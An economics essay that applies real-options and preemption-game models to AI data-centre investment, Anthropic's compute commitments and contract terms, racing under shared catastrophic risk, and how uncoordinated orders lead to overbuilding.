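The labs' customers also have a reason to go slowly. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, by the venture investor Tewari (2026), compares three choices for a company that might adopt AI: full deployment now, a small pilot, or waiting a year. A system installed now captures only a fraction of next year's improvement in AI, because upgrading it takes work. If the company would learn nothing useful from deploying, faster expected progress strengthens the case for waiting over deploying now whenever the probability that the company will want to deploy next year exceeds that fraction. For example, a company that is 80% sure it will want AI next year, and would capture half of the improvement with a system installed now, should become more inclined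 to wait when it hears that models are improving faster.

The same forecast of rapid progress can persuade a lab to order more compute and its customers to postpone large purchases. Tewari also cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after a popular AI assistant appeared in late 2022, and who attribute the cut to the value of waiting. Competition between customers, which Tewari's model leaves out, may explain why many have adopted AI quickly anyway. The case for waiting also applies to parts of a data centre. Installed chips gain almost nothing from improvements in later chips, while the building and its power connection remain useful, so a cautious firm might secure power early and order chips late.

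### What the spending implies about beliefs

Economists can also reason backwards, from what firms spend to what they must believe. Wachter and Wachter do this with a model in which the AI sector's output depends on its capital K and its productivity z. Productivity occasionally jumps by a factor of e^ξ. Firms have to choose next year's capital before they know whether a jump will come, and they build until the last dollar of capital is expected to earn its required return plus its wear. The capital they want is proportional to

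z × Ω^(1/(1−α)), where Ω = 1 − p + p·e^((1−α)ξ)

Here p is the probability of a jump next year, and α measures how much output depends on capital. Wachter and Wachter set α at one third. If p is zero, Ω is one. With an even chance of a 2.7-fold jump, Ω is 1.47, and firms want 78% more capital than if they expected no jump. This change in belief alone raises the desired stock from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion.

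The figure of 2.7 comes from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year and that the $155 billion these firms spent in 2022 just replaced that wear. The firms then had $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion, counting forecasts for 2026 and an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. If productivity jumps by some factor and firms immediately raise their capital by the same factor, the spending has to cover the expansion, one year of wear on the old stock and three years of wear on the new one. The factor that fits is

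e^ξ = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

This calculation sets Ω at about one, so it treats all spending up to 2027 as a response to a jump that has already happened. The model includes hope of further jumps only from 2028, when Wachter and Wachter assume an even chance of one in each of the next two years. They acknowledge that this timing is unrealistic and that earlier hopes would make the inferred jump somewhat smaller. Under their formula, the same capital would be justified after a 1.9-fold jump with an even chance of another next year, or after no jump with an even chance of a 4.9-fold one. Spending figures alone therefore don't show whether a company is responding to better technology or only expecting it.

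A fall in the return investors demand would have a similar effect. Wachter and Wachter assume a constant 15%, and think the required return has, if anything, risen. But if belief in predictable progress had lowered it to 10%, firms would want 22% more capital at the same productivity, and the inferred jump would be 2.2-fold. The estimate therefore doesn't separate the belief that returns will be high from the belief that they will be safe.

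All of this also assumes that the firms, taken together, are not destroying value. In the model, a moderate error in the productivity forecast is enough to turn a good investment into a poor one. If productivity has risen 2.7-fold, the last dollar of capital earns the required 15% a year after depreciation. If it has only doubled, that dollar earns about 8%, and if it has risen by half, about 2%. If it has not risen at all, the dollar loses about 4% a year.

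It isn't yet clear from sales whether the firms are right. At a 15% annual return and 25% annual depreciation, the capital added since 2022 would have to earn about $420 billion a year by the end of 2027. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, and only part of that reaches the owners of the data centres. The rest would have to come from further growth, other AI customers, and advertising and cloud services that AI improves. That is possible, since AI revenue has been multiplying each year, but it is a forecast, and the investment isn't independent evidence for it.

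The differences between firms are another reason for doubt. Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company and get a jump of 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle, although all five have access to much the same technology. Oracle probably expects to gain market share from a small base, but not every firm can gain share. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this problem and the possibility of a bubble. They add that timid managers, or firms protecting a monopoly, might invest too little, in which case the true jump would be larger than they estimate.

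Firms can lose money even if they judge the odds correctly. In the model, there is a one-in-four chance that neither of the two possible jumps arrives, in which case firms would want only $1,763 billion of capital but have $2,966 billion. After a year's depreciation, they would still have about $460 billion too much. In the basic version of the model, they can sell this excess for what it cost, which makes building ahead look safer than it is. If investment were irreversible, firms would hold back some of that spending because of the value of waiting that McDonald and Siegel described.

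### Amodei's trillion-dollar example

Amodei faces a similar choice when he buys compute for Anthropic. In their February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him why he didn't buy far more compute if he expected AI to match a "country of geniuses" within a few years. Amodei replied that revenue might lag behind the technology. He thought it might take one or two years after such AI arrived for revenue to reach trillions of dollars, and he couldn't quite rule out five.

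Amodei has to order data centres a year or two before he can use them. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Amodei ordered enough compute to match, at $1 trillion a year for five years, he said no hedge on earth could save the company even if revenue reached $800 billion. Revenue would be only $250 billion if growth were fivefold instead of tenfold, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

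The conclusion that a one-year error means bankruptcy therefore applies to a firm that buys for the most optimistic case. Amodei said he had bought less, enough to profit from strong growth but not from a tenfold increase every year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that he had earlier described planning around roughly the 10th percentile of his forecasts, a level he thought growth was 90% likely to exceed.

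An example Amodei gave Patel helps show how cautious that is. A lab pays $100 billion for compute, uses half for research and half to serve customers, and earns $150 billion. If it always splits its compute this way, each extra dollar of compute earns $1.50 if there is enough demand and nothing otherwise. A lab that cared only about average profit would keep buying until the chance of enough demand fell to two thirds, where the last dollar earns $1 on average. A lab that buys for the 10th percentile of demand stops when the chance is still 90% and the last dollar earns $1.35 on average. This leaves a margin above cost, like the threshold in McDonald and Siegel's model, but here the reason is fear of bankruptcy.

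In practice a lab can soften the effects of misjudging demand by moving compute between research and customers. If it underestimates demand, it can shift compute from research to customers and make a large profit. If it overestimates demand, it makes a loss but has plenty of compute for research. Anthropic has a lot of room to shift compute to customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and only $2.4 billion on serving customers. But research doesn't bring in revenue soon enough to cover the next compute bill, so this flexibility helps more when a lab has underestimated demand than when it has overestimated it.

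Patel objected that a lab with a "country of geniuses" wouldn't need to wait for customers, since it could set the geniuses to work on new drugs or better AI. Amodei answered that drugs still need trials, factories and approval. He also doubted that $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve much more than $300 billion would, which fits the diminishing returns that scaling laws predict. Patel replied that the difference would matter if a competitor bought the $1 trillion of compute.

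Events since then support Amodei's caution. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third. That is growth of 47%, down from about 145% the quarter before. Another rise of 47% would bring revenue to an annual rate of $100 billion in the fourth quarter, which matches the tenfold path. But growing 47% a quarter for a year after that would multiply revenue by only 4.7, to an annual rate of about $470 billion at the end of 2027, which would be ruinous if Anthropic had a trillion-dollar bill for compute.

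### Who can cancel and who bears the loss

Anthropic published its share prospectus in October 2026 and sold shares to the public in November. Kahn reports that the first public version showed at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Amendments soon raised the total, and EconoTimes puts purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion in the 10 November version. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due from 2031 to 2045.

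These sums are far below the trillion dollars a year in Amodei's example. Revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year would almost cover the first year's payments. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic could probably afford them if its revenue grew by 50% a year, but not if it stopped growing. A one-year delay in tenfold growth would hurt Anthropic but not necessarily ruin it, whereas several years without growth probably would, unless investors kept supplying money.

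Anthropic's income is much less certain than its obligations. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has begun to offer them lower prices in return for fixed minimum payments over several years. By June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. By November, it had committed to pay its suppliers about 83 times that amount.

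The suppliers' contracts differ a good deal in who can end them. Most of the terms below come from *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story carried by KSL and based on a draft of the prospectus from September. The amounts for the three cloud companies are the later minimums from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The SpaceX terms come from Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

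| Supplier | Amount, $ billions | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least 121.3 | None if demand is low: it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | Similar terms |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't remedy it |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | about 161.2 in September | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | nearly 45 over three years | 90 days' notice, which SpaceX can also give |

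The SpaceX contract is the only one of these that gives Anthropic a useful option to leave. Anthropic must give three months' notice, so at $1.25 billion a month, leaving would cost it at most $3.75 billion of a nominal $45 billion. (The September draft put possible spending under its agreements with Musk's company at up to $84.5 billion.) Anthropic would want to leave when compute was plentiful and cheap. But SpaceX has the same right, and would have most reason to use it when compute was scarce and it could use the chips itself or rent them out for more, which is when Anthropic would need them most.

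Radar Digital reports that, as of early November, $213.8 billion of the total was subject to termination rights or unmet conditions, such as some suppliers' need to find sites, financing or official approval. That is 24% of all the commitments but only 6% of those due in the first twelve months, so most of the flexibility comes later. Anthropic also doesn't control all of it. If a supplier can't raise money, Anthropic doesn't have to pay but loses the capacity, perhaps during a boom.

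Under most of these contracts, Anthropic can therefore no longer wait, and it lacks the right to stop halfway that made an early start attractive in Bar-Ilan and Strange's model. It accepted these terms because suppliers need firm promises to build. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies own the assets and borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. If Anthropic could cancel freely, they would have to charge more or build less.

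If demand disappoints, Anthropic's shareholders bear the first loss, because the company must pay for capacity it can't use. If Anthropic ran out of money, its shares could become worthless, but the shareholders wouldn't owe the remaining rent. The suppliers and their lenders would then be left with data centres and chips to rent out in a weak market. Amazon and Google would lose both as suppliers and as shareholders.

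Guarantees such as Broadcom's, which covers most of the debt behind Anthropic's leased Google chips, shift some of this loss again, to the guarantor. Holders of the guaranteed debt rely mostly on Broadcom's financial health, and Broadcom's shareholders bear a risk that depends on how many people pay to use Claude. Forkast described another similar deal, for $36 billion, that was then at a preliminary stage.

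Contract length also matters. Global Data Center Hub notes that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases. When a chip lease ends, Anthropic can choose again, with five more years of evidence about models and customers and better chips available. But it must keep paying for power under the 20-year agreements through several generations of chips, regardless of what it learns about demand.

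## How rivals remove the reward for waiting

The firm in McDonald and Siegel's model can wait because nobody else can make its investment. An AI company that waits may lose customers, chips or a power connection to a rival. How much waiting is still worth depends on what the first firm to invest gains and how soon a second can follow.

### The race to invest first

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms that can each gain by being the first to adopt a new technology. Steven Grenadier later added uncertain demand. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2023) restates his game, in which the first of two firms to invest, the leader, receives all of the market's profit until the second, the follower, invests. After that they share the profit equally.

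Suppose that entering costs each firm $10 billion, the discount rate is 8%, volatility is 50% and nobody expects the market to grow. Let V be the present value of all the market's future profit. A firm without rivals would invest once V reached $32.6 billion, or 3.3 times the cost. With two firms, one has to solve the game backwards:

1. The follower has nobody left to race, so it waits until its half of the market is worth $32.6 billion and the whole market $65.1 billion. Until then, the right to follow is worth F = 22.6 × (V/65.1)^1.44.
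2. The leader gets the whole market at once but will lose half of it when the follower arrives. Investing first is therefore worth L = V − 10 − 32.6 × (V/65.1)^1.44.
3. Each firm compares L with F, and wants to go first if L is larger.

| Market value when the first firm invests, $ billions | Worth of leading | Worth of following |
|---|---|---|
| 32.6 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| 25 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
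| 15 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

If one firm planned to invest at $32.6 billion, its rival would do better to invest just before that than to follow. The first firm would then want to move slightly earlier. This continues down to $20.1 billion, where leading is worth no more than following. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalisation. The two firms are then worth $8.3 billion together, whereas a single firm with the market to itself would hold a right worth about $11 billion.

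At 50% volatility, rivalry lowers the investment threshold from 3.3 times the cost for a firm on its own to 2.0 times for the first of two. At 20% volatility, it lowers the threshold from 1.6 to 1.2. So confidence in the forecast and fear of a rival each lead firms to invest earlier, and together they remove most of the margin that a cautious firm would demand. If the follower got nothing, the first firm would invest as soon as it expected to break even.

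*Strategic capacity investment under uncertainty* (Huisman and Kort, 2015) lets the firms choose how much to build as well as when. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* (Yu, Wen and colleagues) gives a numerical example of this game. The leader invests when an index of demand reaches 123.3 and builds 1.59 units of capacity. The follower invests at 180.9 and builds 1.99 units, and each firm is worth 133.6. The leader builds less because the race makes it build early, while demand is still low.

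### When firms wait for each other

Competition can also make firms wait longer than they would on their own. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if a firm gains little enough by going first, both firms may adopt late and at the same time. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) explains how this can happen in research.

In her model, two firms compete for one patent. Each can pay to start a project, which then has a fixed chance of success per year, and the first to succeed gets the patent. Starting first gives a firm a head start but also gives its rival a reason to hurry, since the rival could now lose the patent while it waits. Both firms can foresee this race, so if a head start is worth little, both hold back.

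For example, suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a 4% chance of success per year, with the same discount rate and volatility as before. By Weeds's formulas, a single firm would start once the patent was worth about $98 billion, while two competing firms could both wait until it was worth $130 billion. But the two firms may still race if each expects the other to start. If the annual chance of success is above roughly 5%, going first becomes so attractive that a race is the only possible outcome. Weeds found that joint delay becomes more likely as volatility rises and less likely as the chance of success increases. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, which models firms that can expand repeatedly, similarly reports joint investment when demand is very volatile or when the market's growth rate is close to the interest rate.

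Waiting is also attractive if the follower can enter more cheaply by learning from the leader's mistakes. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) considers a follower that pays at most half as much as the leader and therefore enters immediately after it. Each firm would rather go second, but neither earns anything if both keep waiting. In the paper's solution, each firm enters at random, at the rate that makes its rival indifferent between entering and waiting.

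Suppose the first firm to enter pays $10 billion, the second pays $4 billion, and each would earn $2 billion a year after entering. A firm that waits to enter first loses $2 billion a year in earnings but saves $0.8 billion in interest, at 8% on $10 billion, so waiting costs it $1.2 billion a year. It saves $6 billion if its rival goes first, so it is indifferent between entering and waiting if the rival enters at a rate of 20% a year. If both firms enter at that rate, the average wait until the first entry is two and a half years, even though either could profit by entering now.

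Dai and colleagues find that when the follower's cost advantage is smaller, firms race at moderate demand because the leader can expect to have the market to itself for a while. At very high demand, both firms would rather be second because the follower would enter at once.

### Which case fits AI

AI has some features that favour racing and others that favour waiting. Weeds notes that if a firm's research becomes more productive the more it does, a temporary head start becomes permanent. AI that speeds up AI research could have this effect, because the lab with the best model could use it to build the next one. Shortages also favour going first. Weeds gives the example of skilled workers, and the same applies to chips and power, since a firm that orders late may have to pay more or wait longer.

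Imitation favours waiting, because a follower spends less if it can copy the leader's methods or start from a model with open weights (parameters that anyone may copy). But imitation does not help a follower get a grid connection. Firms that compete mainly over methods therefore have more reason to wait than firms that compete over scarce equipment and grid connections.

How long a lead lasts also matters. Gundlach and colleagues, who predicted that gaps in loss would eventually shrink, compared test scores too and found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models available. When they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training budget, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. The evidence of catching up is therefore clearer for users with little money than for developers with little money. They also calculate that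 a lead lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. They think a small difference in loss might matter a great deal in direct contests, where a competitor looks for its opponent's weak points.

Recent history suggests that an AI lab can hold a technical lead for about a year without winning the market. OpenAI may have been about a year ahead of Anthropic in adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, yet Anthropic's revenue has been growing faster.

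Rapid growth can also shorten the time the leader has the market to itself. In the worked example, the follower waits until the market is more than three times as valuable as when the leader invested. Frontier-lab revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, and at that rate the wait would last about nine months. The comparison is rough, because firms that expected such growth would choose different thresholds.

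A commercial lead of this length gives a lab some reason to hurry, but not to ignore cost. Scarce equipment and the possibility that AI will soon speed up its own research are stronger reasons, though past leads are poor evidence about that possibility. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can shut rivals out of a race if they cannot leapfrog the leader. AI labs that were behind have so far been able to do so, often with a new method, but they no longer could if automated research kept the leader permanently ahead.

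### What a shared belief in scaling changes

In Weeds's model, firms are more likely to race if research is likely to succeed and if they are less uncertain about what success is worth. Belief in scaling directly affects the first condition. A lab that trusts a scaling law expects a larger training run to work, provided it can pay for it, whereas a lab that depends on a new idea can't know when or whether its researchers will find one. Labs that trust scaling therefore compete on capital instead of ideas, for things that they can order before their rivals do and that nobody can copy.

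The belief also lets each firm use its rivals' data centres to estimate what they will soon be able to do. Labs keep much of their progress secret. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) analyses races with this kind of secrecy, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay. Data centres are harder to hide, and companies announce many of them years before they open.

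Suppose a lab learns that its rival has ordered enough computing capacity for a training run ten times larger than any so far, and that the capacity will be ready in two years. A scaling law lets the lab estimate how good the rival's model will be and when it will arrive, where otherwise it would know only that the rival was about to spend a lot of money. If the lab also needs two years to build, it has to order now to keep up, because evidence of how well the model works and whether customers want it will come too late to use.

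Such estimates can be wrong. Anyone who judged Anthropic's 2026 models by their training compute would have underestimated them. A scaling law also doesn't by itself justify the fear of falling behind. By the Chinchilla formula, a lab with half its rival's compute has only about 11% more reducible loss. To conclude that it must match every order its rival places, the lab also has to believe that customers will abandon a slightly worse model, or that a slightly better one will help its owner pull further ahead.

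### Overbuilding as a defence

*The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay by an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues that rivalry explains much of the pace of data centre building. The investor reasons that if there were only one AI company in the world, it would wait for some revenue, see how new cooling systems performed and put data centres in the best places, even if it knew that AI would be as important as the internet. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can't wait, because each has to defend its share of a cloud business that the essay puts at $250 billion. Whenever one of them builds more, the others feel they must respond, and if they don't secure land, power and labour now, someone else will. Since only companies that can survive large write-offs can take part, the investor concludes that for them "overbuilding may be perfectly rational".

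This argument holds more easily for one firm than for all of them. Suppose a cloud company spends $20 billion on capacity it expects to write off, to protect a business worth $200 billion. The spending is worthwhile if it raises the chance of keeping that business by more than ten percentage points. If a rival does the same, their chances may not change, and each loses $20 billion, though a rich company can survive the loss. Each could still be right to build, because a firm that stopped alone might lose its customers.

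Economists disagree about whether extra capacity would keep rivals out. Huisman and Kort find that a leader trying to deter a second firm builds more than it otherwise would, because this makes the second firm invest later and build less. In *Entry deterrence by timing rather than overinvestment* (2019), Huberts, Dawid and colleagues find instead that an incumbent deters a newcomer by investing earlier and on a smaller scale than it would without the threat.

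Researchers also disagree about how uncertainty affects deterrence. *Uncertainty and Entry Deterrence* (Maskin, 1999) argues that uncertain demand or costs force a company to build more capacity to deter entry, which makes deterrence less attractive. Huisman and Kort conclude that uncertainty makes deterrence more likely. In their model, a newcomer can enter later, and uncertainty gives it more reason to wait, so the leader has the market to itself for longer.

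A rich company may also have less need to hurry than a poor one. Yu and colleagues compare a firm that can expand in two steps with one that can invest only once. The single-investment firm goes first, when demand reaches 122.2, and the flexible firm invests at 159.6 and again at 250.7. The flexible firm is still worth more, 154.2 against 118.7. If it went first, it would have to race again over its next expansion. By letting the other firm go first, it can choose when to make both investments. Amazon and Google resemble the flexible firm because they can add data centres year after year.

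The case for building defensively is strongest for land and power, which are scarce and keep their value, and weaker for chips. The five largest builders' share of the world's AI compute has grown, which could be because the defence is working or because they simply met growing demand. Much of their new capacity goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with Google's and Meta's own models, so it hasn't kept rivals out of the market for AI itself. The Sequoia investor expects competition between the cloud companies to lower prices for start-ups, which would make the business those companies are defending less profitable.

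### A loss that everyone shares

One might expect the danger of a catastrophe to restore the value of waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if the catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally. Two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Let V be the value of safe AGI, p the probability that it is safe, I the cost of deployment and S the follower's share of the prize. If the AI is unsafe, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. Their expected payoffs are:

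Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Suppose deployment costs $100 billion and is 80% likely to be safe, the leader gets the whole $200 billion prize if it is, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. The leader expects to lose $140 billion and the follower $200 billion, so leading is better by $60 billion. If the catastrophe would cost each player $10 trillion, the expected losses are $1.94 trillion and $2 trillion, and leading is still better by $60 billion.

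In this example, a player prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds $125 billion, however bad the catastrophe would be. But the leader expects a profit only above $375 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because a player there will deploy despite expecting a loss. A worse catastrophe widens the region by raising the upper value. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the prize was worth $625 billion.

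Tan proposes two ways to restore waiting. The first is a liability that only the leader bears, so that it doesn't cancel out. If the leader has to pay 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, when its AI proves unsafe, it will wait until the prize reaches the planner's value of $625 billion. The leader would have to post that $2 trillion in advance, which Tan accepts nobody could do. A smaller liability of $500 billion would still make the players wait until the prize was worth $250 billion. Tan also describes a version in which a firm forfeits its deposit if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because the firm would be certain to lose the money, a deposit of $400 billion would be enough in this example, a fifth of what Tan's formula requires.

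The second remedy is to share the prize, for instance through an agreement made in advance to distribute very large AI profits. The follower's share has to reach

S* = (1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D)

which is 40% here. As the possible loss grows, the required share approaches one half, at which point going first has no advantage.

Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, because AGI would bring its owner military and political dominance as well as revenue. In the commercial market so far, however, several labs have grown at once and prices have fallen quickly. If competition already leaves followers a large share, part of Tan's second remedy is in place without any agreement. But we can't tell from this what would happen if one lab's AI gave it power over the others.

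The assumption that the risk is the same whoever leads is also doubtful. If a player thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, leading reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by $100 billion in the example. That cancels the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy for a prize of any size. Tan calls this incentive the saviour premium. It grows with D, so the players who fear catastrophe most may race hardest if each believes it is the more careful one. A player who trusted its rival more than itself would have a reason to hold back.

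The argument's most important limit is that Tan compares leading only with following, and leaves out the case where both players wait and avoid a catastrophe for the time being. In the example, a player that waits loses $200 billion if its rival deploys and nothing if its rival also waits. Leading loses $140 billion, so it is better only if the rival is more than 70% likely to deploy. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, that threshold rises to 97%. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter a player who thinks its rival might wait. Tan replies that the race is already under way and that each player should assume the other will accelerate.

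In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow both firms to stop. The danger in their model comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop, and they keep earning money from what they have already built. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. The firms then face a coordination problem, and whether they race depends on what each expects the other to do.

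In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the shared loss doesn't cancel either, because each lab's speed adds to the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs. With three labs, each bears a third of the hazard it adds. Gan assumes that a lab's impatience is 0.25% a month. A lab that weighed only its impatience against its share of the hazard would therefore accept a month's delay if this reduced the total hazard by more than three times that figure, or 0.75 percentage points. At the speed Gan assumes for racing labs, a month's delay would reduce it by 8.3 points. In the model, only the contest for the prize can explain why they still race.

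This contest explains a larger share of the danger when racing is riskier. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference between racing and a pace the labs would choose together. At a 25% chance, it accounts for 44%. To calculate these shares, Gan removes the contest and the labs' disregard for each other's losses in both orders and averages the results. The shares are not independent evidence that labs race for the prize, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce the assumed speed.

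In Gan's model, imitation can also slow the race. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. In practice, open releases come later and leave out private research, so they can weaken the contest for the prize without ending it.

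## How separate plans become too much capacity, and how a slump starts

Companies in a race can each have a good reason to build early and still collectively overbuild, adding more capacity than customers will rent at prices that repay its cost. This can happen simply because capacity takes years to build and nobody coordinates the orders.

### Ordering for the same customers

Suppose four cloud companies together run 10 gigawatts of AI data centres when demand jumps to 14 gigawatts and stays there. New capacity takes two years to build, and each company tracks its own orders but not its rivals'. At first, each sees 4 gigawatts of unmet demand and orders a quarter of that, 1 gigawatt. A year later, none of the new capacity has opened and prices are still high. Each company subtracts the gigawatt it has on order, sees 3 gigawatts of demand that nobody seems to be building for, and orders a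 quarter of that, another 0.75 gigawatts.

| Years after the jump | Capacity, gigawatts | Demand, gigawatts | New orders, gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 | 0 |

A single owner would have ordered 4 gigawatts once, but the four companies end up with 3 gigawatts too many. If building took three years instead of two, they would place another round of orders before anything opened and end up with 5.25 gigawatts too many.

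A surplus of 3 gigawatts would be expensive. The Nvidia chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost $50–60 billion, according to *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！美国债市“挤爆了*, 董's October 2026 Chinese report on AI borrowing. At Wachter and Wachter's annual rates of 25% for depreciation and 15% for return, $50 billion of chips must earn $20 billion a year after running costs. If customers' total spending on compute stays the same whatever its price, the surplus cuts this income by 18%, to $16.5 billion, and the return falls to 8%. Even if each company had allowed for half of its rivals' orders, the return would have been only 11%.

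Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson found this pattern in shipping in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), which studied the ships that carried coal, grain and iron ore between 1976 and 2011. A new ship arrives roughly 18 to 36 months after it is ordered. When ships were earning a lot, owners paid high prices for used ships and ordered many new ones, and their later returns were low. Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to owners expecting high demand to last longer than it did and underestimating how many ships their competitors would order. In their model, modest mistakes of this kind are enough to cause large swings in prices and investment.

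Jeon, who studied 17 container-shipping companies between 2006 and 2014, explains the cycles differently. The companies in Jeon's model don't know how demand behaves, so they keep re-estimating it from what they have seen. They grow more optimistic after a few good years and less so after a few bad ones. This amplifies the cycle and gives them stronger reasons to act before their rivals. Publishing everyone's orders would help companies that overlook their rivals, but not those that have misjudged demand from a short history. AI companies have only about four years of mass demand to learn from.

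The companies know a good deal about each other's plans, but many of those plans will not be carried out. The research firm Bernstein estimates that only about 35% of the planned American data centres are credible, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on reporting by the Financial Times and others. So a company is right to discount what its rivals announce, but it has to guess by how much. If most companies discount too heavily, they will overbuild.

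A single owner would also build more slowly, because new capacity lowers the income from the capacity it already has. In *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026), this effect can lead a power company to stop building plants even while demand for electricity is growing. When a cloud company with a quarter of the market adds a data centre, it bears only about a quarter of the lost income, and its rivals bear the rest.

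Fast growth hides such mistakes. A surplus of 3 gigawatts over demand of 14 gigawatts disappears in less than four months if demand doubles every year, but lasts more than a year if demand grows by 20% a year.

### Building because a rival has built

Steven Grenadier showed in 1996 that construction can come in bursts even if developers forecast correctly and take full account of their rivals. *Overbuilding and Development Cascades Under Irrational Expectations* (Lv and Fan, 2015) presents a version of his model in which each of two owners can replace an old building with a new one. Like the old buildings, old AI chips earn less once a competitor offers newer ones.

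Suppose two companies each earn $1 billion a year from an old data centre. Replacing it would cost $1 billion a year in interest and wear. A new centre would earn $1.8 billion a year if the rival kept its old one, or $1.5 billion if the rival replaced its own too. A company that kept its old centre after the rival replaced one would earn only $0.4 billion. Replacing first therefore adds $0.8 billion a year in income, which is less than the cost. But if one company replaces its centre anyway, for any reason, the other gains $1.1 billion by following, which is more than the cost, because its old centre now earns so little. Each company then earns $0.5 billion a year after costs, half of what it earned before.

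In Grenadier's model, a building boom can also start while demand is falling. When demand is very high, if one of two companies built, the other would follow at once, so neither gains by going first and both wait. If demand then slips, the second company would no longer follow immediately, and the first to build could have the market to itself for a while. Both may then rush to be first, and because construction takes time, their buildings may open in a much weaker market.

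Lv and Fan add a developer who misjudges demand for its competitor's building. This developer may build too early or too late, and the market can end up with too much space even though both developers try to maximise value. A cloud company that overestimates a rival's prospects might also build at the wrong time.

### Investing to keep up with others

An investor may also put money into a boom despite expecting to lose on average. In *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer (2007) explain this by investors' competition for things they will want to buy later, such as houses in a particular town.

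In a hypothetical town, everyone has $100,000 in savings and will earn another $50,000 before buying a house. A new technology is equally likely to multiply an investment by 1.8 or wipe it out, so investors lose 10% on average. If all the neighbours invest their savings, each will have $230,000 if the technology succeeds or $50,000 if it fails, and house prices will settle at about what they can pay. Someone who doesn't invest will have $150,000 either way and won't be able to afford a house if the technology succeeds, while someone who invests can afford one in both cases. A person who cares most about getting a house therefore has a reason to invest despite the average loss, because investing insures them against being priced out.

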